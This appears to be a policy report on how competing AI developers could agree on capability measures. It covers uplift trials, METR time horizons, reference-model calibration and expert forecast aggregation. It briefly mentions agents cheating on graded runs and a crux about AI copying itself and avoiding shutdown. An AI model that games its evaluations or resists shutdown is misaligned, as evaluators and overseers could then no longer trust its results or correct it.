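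Some promises need hardly any measurement. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, and outsiders can understand that delay without knowing the model's loss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that when laboratories train a new model that could advance the frontier, they shouldn't use it to develop stronger AI for a set number of days. The days are easy to count, but deciding which models could advance the frontier requires a measure such as the index.

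Both Pachocki and Kaplan want to combine several measures, so an agreement would have to specify what happens when the measures conflict. Suppose the limits were a loss of 0.89 and an index score of 145. GPT-4.5 would cross only the loss limit and o3 only the index limit, on either Anthropic's scale or Epoch's. If crossing either limit were enough to stop a developer, both models would trigger a stop. If a developer had to cross both, neither model would, and a company could avoid the agreement altogether by staying within one limit.

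## What should a model's performance be compared with?

To measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, evaluators need a baseline. The main candidates are novices with ordinary tools, novices with an older model, human experts, and a fixed reference model. Each comparison measures something different, and each makes some developers look better than others.

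### The candidates

To measure how much AI adds in total, testers can compare novices who have the model with novices who have only search engines, videos and online textbooks. This tends to give a high uplift figure, so it suits people who want stronger safeguards. It disadvantages a developer whose model is no better than those already in public use, because the model can cross the threshold without giving attackers anything new. The baseline also becomes more artificial as ordinary tools include more AI. In the largest public laboratory trial as of February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had to block AI on participants' devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search results. METR (2026) has a related problem in its studies of software developers, many of whom now run AI agents on several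 tasks at once, so the time they spend on one task is no longer a clear measure of how much AI helps.

Comparing novices who have the new model with novices who have an older one shows what a particular release adds. This favors developers that are behind, because their models add little to the best one available, while the leader is held responsible for the whole advance. If the baseline is updated as better models come out, small steps can add up unnoticed, as in the earlier example of seven releases, but a fixed baseline eventually requires the comparison group to use a chatbot that nobody has used for years.

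An expert baseline shows whether a model can supply knowledge that is otherwise scarce. People tend to find the comparison reassuring while models are weaker than experts and alarming once models surpass them. But a model that beats experts on a written test may still be of limited use to a novice. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Experts' skills change slowly, but many experts now work with AI, so testers have to decide whether to let them use it when setting the baseline.

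A fixed reference model lets developers measure how far a new model has moved from a known point. A developer can show that the new model is weaker than one already judged safe. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can also argue that the new model is about as capable as one made safe by particular safeguards, and will have the same safeguards. The company that built the reference model may have an advantage, because its staff know how to get the best performance from it. The comparison stays stable as public tools improve, but it becomes less informative about what an attacker could do without the new model.

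### How an uplift trial works

In a controlled uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model and compare how many in each group succeed. If volunteers chose their own group, those who picked AI might also be better with computers. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups if there are enough volunteers.

Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience from around Boston, mostly undergraduates. Each had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI, the researchers assigned 76 people to a group with internet access and 77 to a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers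 that normally screen conversations.

The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from. These precautions were useful when the researchers had to lower the pass mark for one task after the last session, which they did before they knew which group the change would help. The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

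Participants could switch freely between the three companies' models, so the trial measured the help they got from all the models together. Comparing developers would require a separate group of participants for each model, which soon becomes expensive.

### How many volunteers a trial needs

In the invented example from earlier, 20% of novices with the internet succeeded and 30% of those with the new model did. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it is real (80% power), and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the 5% level). The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

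n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 people per group. If each attended as many sessions as Hong and colleagues offered, the trial would take about 90,000 hours of volunteers' time.

The choice of baseline changes this number enormously.

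| Comparison group | Success in that group | Success with the new model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with no internet | 10% | 30% | about 60 |
| Novices with internet | 20% | 30% | about 290 |
| Novices with an older public model | 27% | 30% | about 3,500 |

A developer that compares its model with the previous one is unlikely to find a statistically significant difference in any trial it could afford, even if the difference is real.

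Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. About 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power to detect that gap. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. But only five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks. By the formula above, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people per group.

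### One trial, two readings

In the trial, novices' success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

A developer could truthfully report that slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it and that the difference was not statistically significant. It would also be true for a critic to say that the trial didn't rule out a doubling in success, and that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

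Even on a single task, whether the AI group did significantly better than the internet group depended on whether people who dropped out counted as failures. Among everyone in the trial, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group passed, a difference that just missed significance (P = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% and 62.5% passed, which was a significant difference (P = 0.025). The effect was about the same size in both analyses.

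The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't triple novices' success, but weak evidence about smaller increases. Publication also came almost six months after the last session, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case for newer models.

Rivals could avoid some of this argument by agreeing beforehand on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the success rate. If a model counts as crossing it only when a trial finds statistically significant uplift, a developer gains by running a small trial. With 50 people per group, researchers would miss a real rise from 20% to 30% about four times in five. The opposite rule would require safeguards unless the whole confidence interval for the ratio of success rates is below 2. A small trial would then hurt the developer, because its interval would be wide.

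The second rule gives developers a better incentive, but it requires large trials when few people succeed unaided. If 6.6% of novices succeed unaided and the model makes no difference, a trial needs about 460 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. If 20% succeed unaided, about 130 per group are enough. The parties could therefore use much smaller trials by choosing tasks of moderate difficulty, or by agreeing in advance to count partial progress.

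Computer-based tasks are cheaper than laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study using eight biology benchmarks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Asking ten people many questions gives a precise estimate of how those ten perform, but not of how novices in general perform. The study also counted people who could program in Python as novices, because they knew little biology. Competing developers would need to check whether they define "novice" the same way.

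### Measuring a task by how long people take

For software work, METR uses skilled people to measure the difficulty of the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in 2 hours and another in 8, the task counts as a 4-hour task (√(2 × 8) = 4). An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

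chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). An agent with an h of 4 hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 1 hour. If β were 0.5, its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes. A threshold stated as a time horizon therefore has to specify the success rate.

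The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. Horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR was running short of hard enough tasks, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. If two developers had agreed to stop at a horizon of 8 hours, neither result would have settled whether the model had reached it.

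Part of the uncertainty comes from the figures for how long the tasks take people. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured these times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its suite and relied on estimates for the rest. It also leaves out people who try a task and fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis of the data (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that including those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The method therefore suits an agreement about the pace of progress better than one about a fixed level.

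Even the pace of progress needs careful interpretation when it is measured in human time, because multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

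When METR updated its measurements in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. One likely reason is the amount of skilled work required. Having three people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's time, and the tasks might become too easy for new models before the work was finished.

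Another difficulty is that important work often has no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one judgement task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff rated as clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Yet progress on the checkable tasks remained exponential. If developers agreed to use only checkable tasks, they would have precise figures, but only for the work that AI does best.

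### Benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes them too contrived to show whether AI could replace people at work, and that the people timed to set the human baseline are a small and biased sample. METR acknowledges that the tasks lack features of real jobs, such as having to work with others or use limited resources efficiently. Agents also do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

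Company data suggest that the choice between real tasks and benchmarks might matter a lot. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for faulty tools and tasks that nobody could have completed. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times longer.

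Part of that gap comes from using different people as the baseline. METR's times are how long a task takes someone new to the project, while the companies' tasks are normally done by staff who know the code. Naam reports that someone who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this would still leave a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work might explain. The success rate used to define the horizon also matters, since OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Laboratories could therefore publish very different horizons for the same model even if none of them made a mistake.

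In July 2026 METR proposed comparing people and AI by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and AI achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Based partly on interviews with two contributors, it estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models it tested had horizons between $0 and $3,300. This method needs no pass mark and includes the cost of the computing that research uses, but competing developers would also have to agree on wages and computing prices.

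### What laboratories have to hold equal

Two laboratories can use the same test and baseline and still get different scores. To compare their results, readers need to know that the following settings matched.

| Setting | How it can change the result | What the laboratories could agree |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | One team spends a day improving its prompts and another spends a month | Staff time, computing and any further training |
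| Tools | An agent fails because it can't use the software, although it could solve the problem | A standard set of tools and rules for adapting them |
| Token budget | Extra tokens raise some scores by about 12 points and others hardly at all | Scores at several matched budgets |
| Number of attempts | A model that succeeds 20% of the time succeeds at least once in six independent attempts 74% of the time | The number of attempts and whether one success is enough |
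| Safeguards | A refusal looks like a lack of ability | Separate results with safeguards on and off |
| Grading | One team counts a run in which the agent cheated and another doesn't | Shared marking rules, and exchanging some runs for regrading |

Tools make fair comparison particularly difficult, because the same software can suit one model better than another. To give each model a fair chance, METR chooses software for it by trying options on a small set of tasks. It then runs the full test on a separate set, so that the team can't tune the software to the tasks being scored. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a team tried equally hard with every model, especially if one of them is its own. Laboratories could publish two scores, one with standard tools and one with the best setup they found. A large gap would show that the model can do more than its score with standard tools suggests.

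### A reference model as a calibration sample

When two chemistry laboratories disagree about how much lead is in some water, both can measure a sample with a certified lead content. If one of them reads 10% too high, it can look for the fault or correct its other readings. AI laboratories could do something similar by testing exactly the same version of a reference model. Suppose they get these results:

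| | Score of the reference model | Score of its own new model | Odds of success, relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 40% | 55% | 1.83 |
| Laboratory B | 50% | 60% | 1.50 |

B's new model has the higher score, but the reference model also scored higher in B's laboratory than in A's, so B's procedure is probably more generous or more thorough. The last column corrects for this. In A's laboratory, the reference model has odds of 40 to 60 and the new model has odds of 55 to 45, which are 1.83 times as high. If the difference in procedure affects every model equally, A's model would score about 65% in B's laboratory, which is higher than B's model scored.

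The difference in scores between two laboratories' procedures often varies by model, since extra computing helps some models much more than others. Testing several reference models, from weak to strong, would show whether it does. With only 100 questions each, two identical procedures could easily produce scores 10 points apart by chance. The laboratories would need about 200 questions each to distinguish a gap of that size from random variation.

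Nobody can certify a model's true ability the way a standards body can certify the amount of lead in a sample. Testing the reference model can show that A's and B's scores differ, but not which score is right. The higher score often deserves more weight, unless lax grading produced it, because it shows what the model can do when someone tries harder. Finding the cause of the difference is therefore better than adjusting the scores. If A discovers that it gave its agents too few tokens, for example, it can rerun the tests with more.

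National institutes have already used reference models, though not to calibrate each other. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and compared it with two other OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from the American standards agency NIST, reports that o1 solved 45% of the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, while the best reference model solved 35%. On the British institute's "apprentice" challenges, its easiest professional level, o1 solved 36% and the best reference model 46%.

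If the institutes had published only o1's scores, readers might have concluded that the British challenges were harder. The reference models' scores show that the institutes' results also differed on whether o1 was ahead. The cause is unclear, because the challenges were different and NIST warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error. To calibrate their results properly, both institutes would have had to run at least some of the same challenges on the same reference models.

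A laboratory can get the right score from every reference model and still underestimate a new model that needs different handling. In the same exercise, the test version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the institutes changed their prompts and helped the agent recover from errors. NIST says a version better suited to tools might have scored higher.

A reference model has to remain available for years, so a developer that could withdraw it would have too much control. A model with public weights avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy. Its score may still rise as people find better ways to use it, so laboratories would have to record the date and setup of each measurement. Eventually it would fail nearly every task hard enough to be useful for testing new models. Before then, the laboratories could test the old model and its replacement on the same tasks,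 so that later results could be compared with earlier ones.

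## How can parties who disagree about the future agree on forecast inputs?

Parties who disagree about the future can agree on a procedure for choosing forecast inputs and then use the figures it produces. Testing a model doesn't show how many people will try to misuse it or how much harm each successful attempt would do, so developers have to rely on judgement for these inputs. They can combine several people's judgements into one figure. If their views are too far apart for that, they can publish results under more than one set of assumptions, or decide now how each will respond to different outcomes.

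### Asking experts step by step

Structured expert elicitation is a procedure for turning experts' judgements into numbers. The organisers first define the quantity so precisely that nobody could later dispute its value. Suppose two developers want to know how many people will try to make a biological weapon with AI next year. Two experts who disagree only about the meaning of "try" might answer 5 and 5,000, because one counts only people who obtain materials and the other counts everyone who asks a chatbot for instructions.

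Even experienced researchers can have trouble with this step. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer monthly questions from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction. One question asked which of three scenarios the average panelist would choose in 2030 as the best match for AI progress. The researchers reported the answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but someone who expects rapid progress might also expect most of the panel to deny that it has happened. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the wording of a question of this kind.

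Next, each expert privately writes down a best estimate and a range, so that nobody just follows the first or most senior person to speak. The experts then see one another's estimates, usually without names, and discuss their reasons, because one of them may know of a case the others have missed. Afterwards, they privately revise their estimates or leave them as they are.

Finally, the organisers combine the estimates. Rivals should choose the rule for combining them before they see any numbers, and should publish the individual estimates too. In the panel's first three surveys, 51% of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty, so a single combined figure would have hidden the disagreement behind about half the variation.

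### Weighting experts by their record

The organisers can count all the experts equally or give more weight to those who have done well before. The risk analyst Roger Cooke set out the best-known method of weighting in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Along with the questions that matter, experts answer "seed" questions, whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high figure, and should be 90% sure that the truth lies between the low and high figures.

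With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the true values. Cooke's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. An expert whose ranges missed 4 of the 20 values, two on each side, would score about 0.6, while one whose ranges missed 10, five on each side, would score about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies the accuracy score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that experts can't get a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff get no weight.

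In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested the combined forecasts on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies accuracy by the narrowness of the forecast ranges. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights were somewhat better calibrated. This is fairly good evidence for the method, although Cooke was testing his own invention and the test used seed questions instead of the real ones.

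Weighting also requires seed questions that resemble the real question, and on AI the choice of seed questions could decide who gets the most weight. Using the novice laboratory trial described earlier would have favoured superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median virologist expected 30% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40% with AI as well. The median superforecaster expected 8% and 16%, much closer to the results of 6.6% and 5.2%. However, the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

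Questions about AI progress would have favoured other people. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel expected AI to score 75% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026. That month OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for a result like that was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

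Todd chose which forecasts to score, and many of the misses have the same cause, so counting the misses overstates the strength of the evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. On the hacking test Cybench, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasts for the coming year may therefore be much more reliable than forecasts for 2030.

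If the records do favour company leaders, the people with the best record on AI progress also have the most to gain from a particular forecast. The rule for combining forecasts should therefore account for the possibility of dishonest answers.

### How the combining rule changes the answer

Suppose one developer puts the chance of a serious AI-enabled attack next year at 2%, and another puts it at 20%. Their mean is 11%. Another common rule converts each forecast to odds, takes the geometric mean and converts the result back:

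√(2/98 × 20/80) = 0.0714

0.0714 / (1 + 0.0714) = 6.7%

Suppose the first developer still believes 2% but reports 0.1%, hoping for lighter rules. In the last three rows of the table, an outside evaluator adds a forecast of 8%.

| Rule | First developer reports 2% | First developer reports 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of two | 11% | about 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds, two forecasts | 6.7% | 1.6% |
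| Mean of three | 10% | 9.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds, three forecasts | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Median of three | 8% | 8% |

The geometric mean of odds treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as a large one, which honest forecasters of rare events may want. But it also lets one party pull the result down a long way, and a single forecast of 0% would make the result zero whatever the others reported. The arithmetic mean is more vulnerable to exaggerated high forecasts. If the second developer raised its forecast from 20% to 60%, the arithmetic mean would rise from 11% to 31%, but the geometric mean would rise only from 6.7% to 15%.

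The first developer can't lower the median by reporting an even lower figure. It could change the median only by reporting more than 8%, which would raise it.

Suppose the parties must choose one number, and each has a favourite value and likes the result less the further it is from that value in either direction. Suppose also that the rule for choosing the number uses only the favourites they report and treats all parties alike. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the only such rules under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting are those that take the median of the reports, possibly together with some fixed values chosen beforehand.

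The fixed values are useful when there are only two parties, because the median of two numbers is the same as their mean. The developers could agree in advance on a default of 5%, perhaps last year's figure. Forecasts of 2% and 20% would then give 5%, and the result would differ from 5% only if both forecasts were higher or both were lower.

Moulin's result concerns the figure each party wants published, which may differ from the figure it believes. Suppose the first developer believes the risk is 12% but wants the published figure to be 1%. If the other two forecasts are 8% and 20%, an honest report gives a median of 12%, while a report of 1% gives 8%. The developer gains by lying, though the evaluator's forecast limits how far it can lower the median.

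That protection disappears if both developers want a low figure, because they can outvote the evaluator. For example, reports of 2%, 3% and 20% have a median of 3%. The parties would therefore have to negotiate who sits on the panel as well as how to combine the answers.

The parties also have to decide whether to take the median of each input or of the totals those inputs produce. Suppose three experts estimate the number of attacks and the chance that each succeeds. The first says 10 attacks at 10%, the second 20 at 1% and the third 100 at 2%. These estimates imply 1, 0.2 and 2 successful attacks, so the median total is 1. Multiplying the median number of attacks by the median chance gives only 0.4 (20 × 2%). Neither method is wrong, but a developer that saw the estimates before the method was chosen could pick the one whose result it preferred.

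### Paying people to be accurate

A scoring rule rewards or penalises forecasters once the outcome is known. It is called proper if forecasters expect to do best by stating exactly what they believe. One example is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% and says so can expect a score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Saying 5% instead would raise the expected score to 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.1825. In general, misstating a belief by d adds d² to the expected score.

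The Brier score squares a forecast's error, so a small lie adds very little to the expected penalty. Suppose a developer has to pay $1 million times its Brier score, but each percentage point it takes off its forecast saves it $2,000 by allowing lighter safeguards. Reporting 10 points below its true estimate costs it $10,000 on average and saves it $20,000. A penalty ten times as large would cut the most profitable lie from 10 points to 1, but no penalty of this kind would cut it to zero. A real developer could have far more than $2,000 a point at stake.

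The Brier score is especially weak at discouraging false reports about rare events. If a forecaster believes an event has a 2% chance but reports 0.1%, the expected penalty is only 0.0004, about a sixtieth of the penalty for reporting 5% instead of 20%. The logarithmic score, like pretraining loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is stricter about rare events: the penalty for reporting 0.1% instead of 2% is almost a third of the penalty for reporting 5% instead of 20%.

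Forecasts are also hard to score because they can affect the events they predict. If a government delays a model because a forecaster put the chance of an attack at 20%, and no attack follows, that forecaster gets a worse score than someone who said 1%, even if the delay prevented the attack. And nobody can score forecasts about 2100 soon enough to pay the forecasters who were right.

The obvious remedy is to use forecasters with no stake in the decision. Q16 PBC's *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment* (2026) asks members of a new panel on AI capability not to work for any laboratory the panel assesses. This excludes some of the best-informed people, but they could still give evidence to the panel without voting.

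The parties could also get inputs from AI forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But many inputs to a risk forecast are conditional, such as the chance of an attack if a certain model is released. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still thought them worse than the top superforecasters. A developer might also object to a forecast made by a rival's model.

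### How little argument changes people's forecasts

Parties could avoid some of these difficulties if discussion brought their beliefs closer together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, using an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The study defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

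Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and held moderated calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. By the end, each side could describe the other's arguments well.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions accounted for little of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

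The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

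Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also expect a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because those cases alone would bring the current forecast above 0.1%. The two sides would also have learned most from different evidence by 2030, the concerned participants from whether respected alignment researchers changed their minds and the sceptics from whether superforecasters did. Some popular topics, such as whether AI would speed up near-term economic growth, made no difference to the median person on either side.

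The two sides were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms from AI, with a median of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Developers might likewise disagree less if they changed the period or the kind of harm, though the new question would still need to bear on the decision they have to make.

These participants had been chosen because they disagreed, and they were arguing about a distant event. A concrete result had a little more effect. After Parry and colleagues told forecasters how the novice laboratory trial had turned out, 65 of the original 77 gave new estimates of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the spread narrowed considerably. By then the forecasters had also seen one another's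 predictions, so it isn't clear whether those or the trial's result narrowed the spread.

Forecasts don't seem to change much with time either. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a question about AI's impact by 2040 that it had also answered nine months earlier. On the question's scale, level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 10 to the rise of humans. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Agreement on inputs may therefore take a long time if developers wait for their beliefs to converge first.

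Agreement on beliefs may be the wrong goal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs and 24% that nobody had, while 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned under what conditions each side's theory held, which is the kind of knowledge a shared forecast needs.

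### Publishing results under several scenarios

The parties can also make a forecast without resolving their disagreement. They agree on a few scenarios and calculate a result for each, as climate researchers do. Nobody has to accept that any of the scenarios is likely.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for example, the panel forecast the same events under two scenarios, one where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

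| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Suppose two developers accept these figures and, for simplicity, consider only these two worlds. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 60%. The first would put the risk by 2050 at 1.4% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%) and the second at 3.4%. They can publish the table together and let readers apply their own probabilities.

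They may not need the odds. If they had agreed to add safeguards whenever the risk by 2050 was above 0.5%, they would add them in both worlds. With a limit of 2%, the decision would depend on which world they were in, and they would need another way to settle it.

Separate scenarios might have helped with some of the forecasts that Todd scored. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so if Todd had made a separate forecast for each trend, the one for the faster trend would have been much more accurate than the halfway figure.

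A conditional forecast can also stay useful when forecasters get the timing wrong. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants thought AI wouldn't do that until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025.

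By the experts' own reasoning, the relevant figure was then 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later questioned a different group about a similar event, the median was again 0.3%. The groups and the wording differed, so the results may not be inconsistent. Still, developers who adopt a conditional forecast should decide beforehand whether it takes effect automatically when its condition is met, because people may otherwise find reasons to return to their original figure.

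The same study estimated the effect of safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if there were also protection against attempts to trick the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders. Developers could use such forecasts to compare policies even if they disagree about whether AI will ever be that capable.

Scenarios help less when the parties disagree about what would follow from an event. In the adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 25% if METR found the dangerous capabilities, and the median sceptic would put it at 1%. A shared scenario that assumed those capabilities would still leave the two medians 24 percentage points apart.

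Sometimes the parties may know too little to give any single probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about AI risk. In its example, a die has a star on at least one side and at most four, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Developers could report a range like this, but any limit based on it would have to specify which end of the range it applies to.

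### Agreeing now on what to do later

Howard Raiffa, in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), and James Sebenius, in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984), showed how negotiators can use their different expectations instead of trying to reconcile them. In a contingent agreement, the parties decide in advance what each will do under each possible outcome. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions in certain circumstances is a one-sided version of such an agreement.

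Suppose developer A thinks there is a 10% chance that next year's models will enable novices to do dangerous laboratory work, and developer B thinks the chance is 60%. Strong safeguards would cost each developer $40 million and prevent the harm. With no safeguards, dangerous models would cost each developer $100 million in lawsuits and lost business. Weaker safeguards would cost $20 million and halve that loss. An outside group can test both developers' models on novices before release, and we assume for now that its findings are always correct.

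| Agreement | A's expected cost | B's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguards | $10 million | $60 million |
| Strong safeguards now | $40 million | $40 million |
| Weaker safeguards now, as a compromise | $25 million | $50 million |
| Strong safeguards only if the trial finds danger | $4 million | $24 million |

Without the trial, A would choose no new safeguards and B would choose strong ones. Both prefer the contingent agreement to every other option in the table, and they can sign it without settling whether the chance is 10% or 60%.

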